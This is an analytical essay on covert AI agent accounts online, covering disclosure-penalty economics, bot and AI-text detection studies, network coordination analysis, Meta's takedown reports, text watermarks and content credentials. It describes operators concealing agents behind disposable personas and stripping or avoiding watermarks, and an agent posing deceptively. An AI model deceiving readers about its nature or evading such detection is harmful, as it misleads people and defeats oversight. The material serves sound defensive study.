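The platform in the model chooses the penalty for concealing AI use that earns it the most. While AI content is fairly poor, the platform sets a penalty high enough to stop concealment. As AI improves, it sets a moderate penalty and lets some creators conceal their use of AI. Once AI is so good and cheap that every creator uses it, the platform earns the most with no penalty.

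This is because the platform shares its creators' revenue but not their savings. Some creators switch to mediocre AI to save money, which lowers engagement and the platform's income. A penalty can help by pushing them back to making things themselves. If everyone uses AI anyway, labeling doesn't change production costs, so each creator picks whichever option gets more engagement, which also earns the platform more commission. In the example above, a penalty over 0.23 would make the creator disclose, and the item's value would fall from 0.64 to 0.5.

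A heavier penalty is counterproductive here only in that it lowers the platform's profit. Readers may still benefit, and in the model a disclosure requirement always reduces unlabelled AI content. But Wu and colleagues find that once AI content is valuable enough, better detection lowers the profit of a platform that requires disclosure. A platform that cares mainly about revenue would then have little reason to look hard for hidden agents. This is an argument for legal duties on platforms, though the model leaves out some harms that could give platforms a reason to look, such as readers leaving a site they no longer trust.

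### An operator with a thousand disposable accounts

Several of the model's assumptions suit a YouTuber much better than the operator of a thousand forum accounts.

In the model, a creator makes one item and bears the full consequences if the platform catches it, but the operator spreads the risk over a thousand accounts and routinely accepts losing some of them, as TruHeight's contractor did.

The extra loss of trust also depends on viewers remembering who deceived them. If a platform exposes Dana, the operator can return as Chris, with no history. The platform can't withhold the operator's revenue either, because a headphone maker pays for the comments directly. The platform's main remaining sanction is to remove the account, and the operator then only has to buy a new one.

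A penalty also would not push such an operator back to human writing, because the operator would not write a thousand comments a day by hand. Its realistic choices are to conceal its use of AI, disclose it or stop.

The model treats each detection as separate, so it can understate how many accounts a platform could remove. A thousand accounts under one operator may share a supplier, a schedule or a style, and a platform that finds the connection could remove all of them together. Reddit, however, failed to find the connection between the Zurich researchers' accounts.

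Running agents can cost very little. In a statement that Smith (2026) reposted, Tang said that iLands had more than 27,000 agents, each spending about 230 of its "tokens" a day, and that 1,000 tokens were worth roughly a dollar of computing. At that rate, one agent costs about 23 cents a day, and a thousand cost about $230.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 accounts, each making one undisclosed post a day that earns $2, and a replacement account costs $1. If the platform removes 600 accounts every evening, after people have read the posts, the operator earns $2,000, spends $230 on computing and $600 on new accounts, and keeps $1,170. If the platform removes the same 600 accounts before anyone reads their posts, the operator earns $800 and loses $30 after the same expenses. A platform may therefore achieve more by acting sooner than by threatening a harsher punishment.

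### What would a $53,088 penalty deter?

Legal penalties are far larger than the price of an account. The maximum penalty for a knowing breach of the US fake-review rule is $53,088. Suppose a fake review earns $2. A rational operator who cares only about money will stop if the chance of paying the full penalty is more than about 0.004%, or one in 26,500.

That rule covers fake reviews, not every missing AI label. The likely maximum penalty for breaching California's bot law is $2,500, so the chance would have to exceed 0.08%. New York's synthetic-performer law sets a $1,000 penalty for a first violation, so the chance would have to exceed 0.2%.

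An operator is much less likely to pay a penalty than to be detected, so all of these chances are harder to reach than they sound. Suppose a platform detects half of all fake reviews, investigators identify the operator behind one in a hundred of those, and the regulator wins a case over one in a hundred of the reviews traced. The chance of a penalty is then 0.005%, and the expected cost is $2.65, just enough to outweigh the $2. If only one in five of the operators who lose can pay, the expected cost falls to 53 cents, and posting fake reviews is profitable again. These percentages are invented, and they show only how quickly the expected cost of a large penalty shrinks when several steps must succeed before anyone pays.

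Some operators have practically no chance of having to pay a fine, whatever its size. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous even after coming forward, and no one can fine an operator they can't identify. An operator abroad may be easy to identify but still avoid paying if no local court will enforce an American judgment. Raising the maximum penalty to $500,000 would make no difference in either case.

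Even certain detection may not deter an operator who can't pay the penalty. Suppose someone's agents post 10,000 fake reviews and earn $20,000, which the operator spends. The maximum penalty is about $531 million, but if the operator has only $10,000 in other assets, a court can take no more than that, and the operator still comes out $10,000 ahead. In milder, real cases, Devumi's owner paid a tenth of the judgment against him, and TruHeight paid less than a fifth of the one against it.

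A well-known headphone maker with assets in the United States faces a different calculation. A thousand fake reviews would earn it $2,000 and expose it to as much as $53 million in penalties, and a single leaked email could reveal all of them. Such a company has a strong reason to follow the rules, unless it can hire someone else to run the agents and avoid learning how they work.

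## Can undisclosed agent accounts be detected?

A penalty deters only operators who expect to be caught. Platforms and researchers can look for hidden agents in a single text, in one account's full activity, or in the links between many accounts. Detection generally improves with more evidence. A short post reveals very little, a long posting history reveals more, and a large group of accounts run by one operator usually shows signs of shared control.

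### Single texts

Some text detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Others use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Researchers sometimes ask a chatbot whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Unlike watermark detection, these methods don't need the model's developer to have marked the output.

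AI-text detectors can work well on long texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release, so any AI verdict had to be wrong. Both detectors very rarely called an essay AI-written. They made more mistakes when the researchers also counted verdicts of "mixed" authorship, and GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts. This is a problem for platforms because many real people now write with some help from AI.

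AI use in social media posts is much harder to detect. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) took 3,000 human posts about nine disasters and made three more versions of each: the original with AI-corrected spelling and grammar, a new AI-written post containing the same facts, and a more emotional version of the AI-written post. They then tested 14 detector set-ups on the collection.

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The 14 detector set-ups scored between 0.402 and 0.517, so none was much better than guessing and some were worse. With the threshold set to flag almost no human posts, the best set-up caught 3.6% of the AI posts.

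Training a detector on other disaster posts raised its score to 0.817, but most of that gain was probably not real. Zhou and Zhan built a simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, punctuation and hashtags. It scored 0.784 at separating the original human posts from the factual AI ones, while the trained detector scored 0.733. When the researchers evened out the surface differences, the trained detector's score fell to 0.594. The detector had mostly learned formatting differences that could easily change on another platform or with another model.

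In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) got better results by training detectors on more realistic examples. They had two language models imitate 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, replying in the same discussions as the people they copied. The best detector scored 0.969 on new messages from this collection, but no version scored above about 0.72 on posts by actual Twitter bots, which were not in the training data.

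The same detector scored higher on longer messages, with 0.920 on those under 50 characters and 0.990 on those over 150. The size of the model that wrote the text also affected scores, especially for detectors that measure how predictable text is. One of these, Fast-DetectGPT, scored 0.737 on text from the smaller model and 0.629 on text from the larger one. Both models were open-weight and well short of the best now available, so a detector needs regular retraining to remain useful.

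Before language models, bots mostly posted templates and copied text, and this repetition made them detectable. An agent can write a new, fluent comment every time. OpenAI, which had more access to ChatGPT than anyone else, released a classifier for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and later withdrew it because it was unreliable.

### Whole accounts

Detection tools can use an account's profile, history and contacts as well as its texts. Botometer, a free tool and the one social scientists used most to find bots on Twitter, combined over 1,000 such features into one score. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* lists the main groups of features: personal data, friends, social networks, the timing of activity, language and emotion. It also reports that Botometer version 4 had an AUC of 0.99 under test conditions.

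Botometer did much worse outside those conditions. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 daily for three months in 2019. Most of their 4,134 accounts should have been easy to classify, including those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and bots, most of which described themselves as such. The researchers also added a set of accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled.

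The overall AUC was 0.85. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then adjusted the mix so that 15% of the accounts were bots, an estimate for Twitter as a whole, and applied a threshold from another study. Of the accounts flagged as bots, 41% were human, and the tool missed about 80% of the real bots. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27% of the self-described bots in the main set were above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another, so a study's results could depend on the day of data collection. The researchers looked at 27 politicians whom the tool had wrongly flagged and found only one who had automated anything, by copying her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

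Botometer's developers had advised against treating every account above a fixed score as a bot, and a later version addressed some of the criticism. But a platform that wants to label or ban accounts has to choose a cutoff.

#### Why the test scores were so high

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues attributed the gap between tests and practice to simplistic collection and labeling of the test data. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), they replaced elaborate bot classifiers with decision trees that classify each account using at most four yes-or-no questions. On most of the standard datasets, the trees were nearly as accurate as the best published models.

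In one popular dataset, checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake" was enough to classify 98% of accounts correctly, because the human accounts came from earlier research on how people tweet about natural disasters. In another, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, about five points below the best model. Its creators had started from well-known users and automatically labelled every verified account human.

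Such rules are useless on other datasets. Hays and colleagues trained more powerful classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the others, and most did no better than guessing. Training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out didn't help much either, except where the datasets shared accounts or came from the same research group. A classifier may therefore score well on a benchmark only because it has learned how the examples were collected, much as the disaster detector learned formatting.

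#### The botnet that quoted its own refusals

Language models then removed some of the real differences between bots and people. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests, because careless operators had let their bots post these refusals. The search found 9,112 accounts, but a check of 100 suggested that about three-quarters belonged to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's answers.

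Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites, one of them called fox8.news. The researchers used those links to find 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet. The accounts promoted cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies and replied to one another. Of their 1,205 error messages, 81% were refusals to write something harmful or negative, although requests of that kind are also the most likely to be refused.

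Botometer caught almost none of the botnet's accounts. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the tweets in which ChatGPT had identified itself. OpenAI's classifier separated the botnet fairly well from an equal number of humans when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores for each account. But when they tried it on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. It had flagged some people because they had posted little besides "thank you" or "amen".

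#### Averaging many posts

Better detectors have since made this averaging more useful. The table gives AUCs that Trokhymovych and colleagues measured on the fox8 accounts and a matching set of humans:

| Detector | One post | Whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| OSM-Det, trained on other social media text | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Classifier trained on imitated users | 0.720 | 0.989 |

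Averaging helps because a detector's random mistakes on single posts partly cancel out, while a small consistent difference remains. The classifier in the last row reached about 0.97 with only 20 posts per account. If its scores followed a bell curve and its mistakes on different posts were unrelated, 20 posts should have raised it from 0.72 to over 0.99. It probably fell short because the mistakes are related. Someone whose style resembles a chatbot's will resemble it in every post, so averaging won't correct the error.

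*TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a system that combines an account's behaviour with the average, spread, highest and lowest of its posts' scores, and the share of posts that score above a threshold. This could help detect accounts that a person and an agent share, because an average alone would hide the mix of human and agent posts.

The 0.989 still makes detection look easier than it is. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that the fox8 bots date from 2023 and were easy to spot because their own posts revealed them as bots. The human accounts in the comparison predate ChatGPT, so they don't include people who use it to edit their tweets. The researchers advise against using their models for automated bans and want a person to review any decision to punish an account.

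### Why most flagged accounts can be human

Human review is necessary partly because a detector that rarely mistakes a person for an agent can still flag more people than agents. This can happen when agents are a small minority of accounts, as they may be on a real platform, whereas test sets often contain about as many bots as people.

Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are undisclosed agents. Its detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. It flags 9,000 of the agents. It also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 people, so the total is 28,800 accounts, of which only 31% are agents. The result depends heavily on how common agents are:

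| Agents among a million accounts | Agents flagged | People flagged | Agents as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |

If the platform in the middle row automatically banned every flagged account, it would remove more than two people for every agent. An automatic "AI" label does less damage than a ban, but more than two-thirds of the labels would be false. Readers tend to find labelled posts less credible, so 19,800 people would lose credibility because of a false label. Wording such as "suspected AI-generated", which Chinese platforms must use when they detect signs of AI, conveys the uncertainty better, but it would still appear mostly on the wrong accounts if the detectors were no better than this one.

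For nine out of ten flags to be correct while still catching 9,000 agents, the platform could wrongly flag only 1,000 people, or about 0.1% of its human users. It can lower its error rate by requiring a higher score, but it will then miss more agents, and the 3.6% catch rate on disaster posts shows how many it could miss.

It is more practical to run a second check on the flagged accounts. If another detector had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, it would also flag 8,100 of the agents and only 396 of the people, so 95% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two text detectors probably wouldn't achieve this, because they are likely to be wrong about the same people. A check of the account's login records or contacts would be more independent of the first detector. The platform could also have staff review every flagged account, but this would take 2,400 hours at five minutes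 each, and the reviewers would make mistakes too. Yang and Menczer concluded that even experts couldn't easily tell what the fox8 accounts were by looking at them one at a time.

The same errors matter much less to someone who only wants to know how many agents there are. If the error rates are known, the true share of agents is

(share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate).

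In the example, the detector flags 2.88% of accounts, and (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) gives the true share of agents, 1%. The platform could publish that figure without accusing anyone. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrects for both types of error when it estimates how much text on the web is AI-written, using pages from before 2022 to check how often its detectors wrongly flag human writing. But when agents are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the real rate were 2.5% and the platform assumed 2%, it would report that about 1.6% of accounts were agents instead of 1%.

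### Networks of accounts

Investigators can avoid many of these problems by looking for accounts that act together, an approach older than language models. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2010) described a web service that followed political messages on Twitter and looked for suspicious ones partly by the shape of the network through which they spread.

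The most thorough test covers astroturfing campaigns run mainly before ChatGPT. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, analysed 33 large campaigns, nearly all from data that Twitter released. They linked two accounts that posted the same message within one minute of each other, or that repeatedly reposted the same message within a minute. On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts had at least one such link.

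The researchers compared some of the campaigns with ordinary users who were about as active, lived in the targeted country and, in the stricter comparison, used the same hashtags. For Russia's campaign in the United States, the method caught over 80% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary users. At that rate, it would still wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million ordinary users. However, each campaign's accounts formed a large connected cluster, while the ordinary users formed only small clusters or none, so an investigator can concentrate on the large clusters.

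Because real movements also coordinate, Schoch and colleagues tested whether one could be mistaken for a fake. They studied a German campaign in which people posted personal messages to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. Its supporters shared a hashtag and a cause but coordinated their messages no more than random users did. Real supporters respond to one another over hours or days and use their own words.

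The researchers attribute the difference to how astroturfing campaigns employ people. Organisers can't closely watch their paid workers, who don't care about the cause, so the workers copy messages and leave personas half-finished. They also tend to post during office hours and take weekends off.

The 74% may be somewhat too high, because Twitter might have found the campaigns by similar methods and missed those that behaved differently. Schoch and colleagues therefore included a South Korean campaign whose account names came from the laptops of secret service officers. This is a much better test, but it covers only one campaign.

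#### What agents change

AI agents can keep varying their wording and have no office hours, so two of these clues are weaker than they were.

Operators have a harder time removing every sign that their accounts share a purpose. The fox8 accounts posted tweets written by ChatGPT, but they all promoted the same websites. Each account also had about 14 followers from within the botnet, whereas real people's follower counts vary widely. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of users interested in AI.

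Shared infrastructure is another clue. The three websites shared an internet address and were registered within two days of each other. Outsiders can sometimes find such links between websites, but only the platform can see where its users log in from. This is a major reason why platforms can find networks that academics can't, and why academics struggle to check what platforms report.

#### Adding up weak signals

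*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, PLOS ONE, 2026) combines text detection with a search for coordination. Grimme mixed GPT-written messages into real social media data and used a detector to score each message separately. He then combined the scores by user, period and topic to look for small campaigns, and the method recovered clear patterns from the ones he had planted.

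A detector that is unreliable on single posts can still reveal an unusual pattern across many. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human posts, and 100 posts about a hospital referendum appear within an hour. If people wrote them all, it should flag about two. If its errors are independent, the chance of it flagging 15 or more would be less than one in a hundred million. Fifteen flags would therefore give the platform good reason to investigate, although it still wouldn't know which of those posts were AI-written. It would also have to rule out innocent explanations, such as dozens of residents pasting in the same chatbot's summary.

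Grimme also applied the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the planted campaigns because nobody knows which election posts were AI-written. Part of the increase could come from ordinary voters who had started using chatbots. The method is probably most useful for helping investigators decide where to look.

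### How far to trust Meta's figures

Meta has much better data than any of these researchers. Its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers networks that the company removed from Facebook and Instagram, mostly in the first half of the year. Meta classes them as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Meta identified some use of generative AI in every network of this type that the report describes.

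Some operations used AI only to generate profile photos, while others created complete personas with matching AI-made photos, videos, biographies and research articles. A commercial operation based in Israel connected its accounts to an AI company's model to automate commenting at scale, and tailored each comment to the discussion. It aimed to make the network's main accounts look popular.

Meta nevertheless concludes that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective". It says it found these networks through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, which better-written comments do little to hide. In another case that supports this conclusion, Meta found about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to store for later use. Most were dormant, so a text detector would have had nothing to analyse.

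Meta can count only the networks it finds, so its report would look the same even if behavioural detection missed half of all AI-run networks. Meta also has an interest in telling the public and regulators that its defences work. Still, the report shows that using AI doesn't by itself make a network undetectable.

Detection described as "effective" can also be slow. About 184,200 accounts followed the Pages of one network that originated in France and Spain and targeted several African countries. Some of those followers may have been fake, but Meta says the operators used patriotic advertisements to attract real ones before introducing political content. Removing the network stopped further posts, but people had already read the earlier ones.

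Outside investigators could estimate what a platform misses by searching for networks without its help and then comparing lists. If they found 20 and the platform had already caught 15 of them, a reasonable guess is that it catches about three-quarters of all networks. This works only if the two searches are independent, and platforms and investigators often share tips. A platform could also let auditors run harmless test accounts and see how many it removes. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit was an unintended test of this kind, though much more harmful, and the site's filters caught 21 of the 34 accounts.

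Meta is more cautious about the future, describing the defenders' advantage as "real, but likely not indefinite". At the time, it had not yet seen criminals or propagandists use AI agents on a large scale. The reports of Chinese, Iranian and Israeli agent campaigns came out a month later, but they don't necessarily contradict Meta, since a few hundred agents is a small number by its standards. However, most of the evidence that behavioural detection works comes from campaigns in which people still made many of the decisions.

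### A single well-run account

Network methods compare accounts, so they don't help when an operator carefully runs a single agent. There is no second account that posts at the same moment, repeats the same message or logs in from the same place. The platform has only the account's own behaviour and texts, which are weaker evidence.

An account's behaviour may be enough to identify it as an agent if the operator is careless. No person could have matched MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of continuous activity. But an agent that does only a little each day doesn't stand out this way, and many people post at odd hours or on a regular schedule.

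A single account can't fake a crowd, which limits what it can do in a national election. Network detection therefore achieves a good deal if it forces operators to use one account at a time to stay hidden. But one account can still have a lot of influence in a small community. A hobby forum may have only a few dozen regular members, and someone who is always friendly, well informed and willing to answer questions could become one of its most trusted members.

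Suppose a marketing firm runs only Dana, its invented headphone enthusiast, who posts three times a week. A moderator would need almost seven weeks to collect the 20 posts that gave good results on the fox8 accounts, and many members would have read Dana's recommendations by then. If the detector flagged Dana, the moderator still couldn't be sure that she wasn't a human member flagged by mistake. Even a perfect text detector would show only that a model writes the posts. It couldn't show whether Dana is a real hobbyist who has a chatbot polish her rough notes or a persona paid for by a headphone maker.

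## What can provenance marks and verified identities prove?

A moderator who suspects Dana, the invented headphone enthusiast, would have an easier job if someone had already attached evidence to her posts or account. Model developers can mark text as their models generate it, image tools can sign their files, and other organisations can vouch for whoever holds an account. Such evidence can be much stronger than a detector's estimate based on writing style. But each type proves only something specific, and an operator can avoid most of them.

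### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that readers can't see but software with the right key can find. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple scheme. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every token in its vocabulary a score before choosing one. The watermarking software steps in just before the choice:

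1. It uses the previous token and a secret rule to set the starting point of a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

The lists change with every token, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next. The bonus matters most when several words would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which a model could continue with "overcast" or "grey". But after "Barack", the next word is almost certainly "Obama", with or without the bonus. Watermarks are therefore weaker in computer code, arithmetic and plain statements of fact.

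Anyone who knows the secret rule can later recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without needing the model. The test compares that count with what luck would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *g* is the number of green tokens in the text, *T* is the total number of tokens, and *γ* (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A person who doesn't know the lists will use about *γT* green tokens by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which measures how much that count usually varies. So *z* is how many standard deviations *g* is above the expected count.

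Suppose half the vocabulary is green (*γ* = 0.5), 64% of a post's words are green, and each word is one token. A 50-word post then has 32 green words instead of the expected 25, which gives a *z* of about 2. A 500-word post has 320 instead of 250, which gives about 6.3. Roughly 2% of human posts would reach a *z* of 2 by chance, but fewer than one in a billion would reach 6.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 human texts would pass. With 64% green words, a post needs just over 200 words to reach that threshold.

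Fresh watermarked text can contain more than 64% green tokens. In the researchers' main test, about 80% of the tokens in 200-token passages were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. At 80%, a passage needs only about 45 tokens to reach the threshold.

A platform with the key could also get round the length problem by adding up an account's posts. Ten 50-word posts with 64% green words give the same *z* as one 500-word post, so Dana's three posts a week would produce a clear result in under four weeks. The count has to skip repeated phrases because the same pair of words always gets the same colour. Otherwise, a person who ends every post with the same slogan could appear to be an AI. Adding up posts also works only if the same key marked every post. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, and each company can find only its own mark.

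### Watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

Google uses a scheme called SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. Instead of using a green list, the software in effect draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. The key and the preceding few tokens decide each match. More probable tokens enter the tournament more often, so they still usually win. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind tested this on part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

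Whether an agent's text is marked depends on the company behind its model. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists all the company's recent models as watermarked worldwide, including through the API, which agents normally use. An operator whose agent runs on one of these models can't simply turn the mark off. The exceptions are six older models, whose marks may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of word choices.

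OpenAI chose differently when it announced its own watermarking scheme, textGrain, in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT users in the EU would get the mark by default within weeks, while API customers anywhere would get it only if they switched it on. An operator who wants to hide an agent can therefore leave the mark off.

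In OpenAI's own tests, its detector worked better on longer passages. At a target of 1% false positives, it found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics. After a quarter of the words had changed, it found the mark in only 17% of passages.

Such a steep drop is plausible for a scheme that looks back over several tokens. In the green-list scheme, a token keeps its mark only if both it and the token before it survive. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of tokens keep their marks. If the mark depends on the previous four tokens, all five must survive, and the share falls to 24%. Longer texts also withstand editing better. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that an attacker who knew the lists and changed the worst possible 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text would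 still leave a *z* of about 6.3, but forum comments are rarely that long.

#### False alarms

Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that a watermark detector's real error rate can be much higher than the advertised one. This weakens the detector's apparent advantage over a style detector, which is that its developer can calculate how often it will be wrong.

The first is that the calculation often averages over all possible keys, while a company uses one key for everything. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human text and the remaining 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is the promised 1%, but a company that draws a bad key will wrongly flag 10%. When the researchers rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report and tried 1,000 keys, the average stayed near 1%, but some keys wrongly flagged considerably more.

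The other reason is that some detectors, probably including Google's, set their threshold using a sample of human text, so their error rate holds only for text that resembles the sample. On Python code, SynthID exceeded its advertised rate with every key. In the worst cases across the text and image watermarks tested, detectors with an advertised rate of 1% wrongly flagged over 40% of unmarked content. Forum posts are more like ordinary web text than Python is, so the errors there may be smaller, but a moderator can't assume so.

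Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold. To keep false positives to 1%, a company could allow for a 0.5% chance of having drawn a bad key and a 0.5% error rate with any other key. Under their proof, it must then flag only results that would occur by chance less than once in 40,000 times. In the green-list test, that means a *z* slightly above 4, close to the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose. The proof doesn't cover detectors that rely on a sample of human text, such as SynthID's, and Dao and colleagues advise against using those at all for serious accusations.

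#### Who can check for a mark

Few people can run these tests. Anthropic offers its text detector privately to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations one by one. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", which is a fair reason for caution.

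Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company is marking its text, either. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key, using a published method that repeatedly asks a model to choose between a few words in controlled contexts. The method had worked on models that its designers watermarked themselves, but it found no watermark in ten set-ups on Claude Fable, which Anthropic describes as watermarked. A redesigned test did find a pattern that two other Claude models lacked, but Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and unevenly, so the result was officially inconclusive. An unwatermarked model from another developer could also produce a pattern of about the same size. For now, regulators will need a company's detector or key to check whether it complies.

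#### What a mark leaves open

A detected mark shows that a particular company's model probably generated many of the words. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude generated every word. The mark contains no information about the user, which protects people such as the dissident lecturer who publishes through an agent, but also means that readers can't use it to trace an operator.

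The absence of a mark proves even less, largely because users of open-weight models run the software that chooses each token and can leave out the watermarking step. Researchers have tried to solve this by putting the mark into the model itself. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) change only the final layer, which converts the model's calculations into scores for each token. They report that the mark withstands paraphrasing and further training better than earlier marks.

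Further training can still weaken such marks. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested a mark that developers train into a model's weights before release. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught 70% of marked text after 300 steps of additional training and 37% after 1,500 steps. The best earlier methods caught 48% and 23%. More importantly, a developer must choose to include the mark. The groups in China, Iran and Israel that ran covert campaigns on open-weight models could choose an unmarked model, or use one to paraphrase marked text.

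### Signed metadata

Images and video can carry a different kind of evidence called Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to a file. C2PA, the nonprofit body that maintains the standard, says in its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) that these records are meant to show who created a file, whether AI was involved and whether anyone edited it afterwards.

When an image generator makes a picture, it creates a record of having done so and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then signs the record and the hash with a private key, and attaches a certificate that links the matching public key to the company that runs the generator. Software that checks the picture recalculates the hash, uses the public key to test the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted organisations. If someone has changed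 the picture or the record since it was signed, the check fails.

A valid signature proves that the signer made the attached statements about that exact file, which is more than a watermark can prove. It doesn't prove that the statements are true or complete. Someone can pass an AI-generated picture through ordinary editing software and get a validly signed file whose record doesn't mention AI, even though a watermark in the pixels still identifies the picture as AI-generated. The record also needn't name a person. Anthropic's credentials contain no information about the user, although an add-on described by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, lets creators and publishers attach their identity.

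The system suits files much better than comments. When someone copies a paragraph from a signed document into a comment box, the metadata isn't copied with it. An image can also lose its metadata, for example when someone takes a screenshot or saves it in another format, but platforms receive the whole file on upload and could read the metadata before discarding it. Checking is also far more open for images than for text, since both Anthropic and OpenAI offer public tools for images.

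#### What platforms do with the records

OpenAI has added C2PA metadata to images since 2024, so platforms have had time to prepare. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

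An IPTC analysis traced the failures to differences in the metadata that AI companies write and platforms read. OpenAI and Google put their AI statements in C2PA records, while Meta used an older metadata field. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not the older field, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex records, so it got the same score as LinkedIn but missed a different company. Instagram seemed to read only the older field, which Meta, its parent company, used.

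These faults look fixable. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places, and its managing director told Indicator that platforms have the talent and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Until they do, a missing label is very weak evidence that an image wasn't AI-generated. If Dana's lifelike portrait came from one of these tools, a reader on Instagram would most likely see no label. Even a label on the portrait wouldn't prove that an AI wrote her comments, since real people also use AI-generated profile pictures.

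### Identifiers for agents

Unlike a mark on content, an agent identifier refers to the agent itself. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration as well as a model name. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, along with an "agent card" of further information. The identifier could link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer, though perhaps only certain people could see that link.

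*AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype that gives each AI system contributing to scientific research a permanent number and a public profile. The profile should list the system's name, type, underlying model, published work and human operator. A journal could look up the number when it receives a paper.

If a registry had required such a record from MJ Rathbun, Scott Shambaugh might have known whom to contact on the first day. But the registry would have had to check the operator's name, because the agent had named its own account when someone asked who deployed it, and an unchecked entry would prove only that somebody had registered.

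*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes other weaknesses of agent identifiers. Attackers could steal an identifier and act under it, or use it to target an agent and its user. A service only for agents can require an identifier from every visitor, but on a forum that also admits people, an agent can omit its identifier and pass as a person. Identifiers are still mostly proposals and prototypes, and they will probably work best for agents that want something in return, such as permission to buy things or submit papers.

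#### Signed requests

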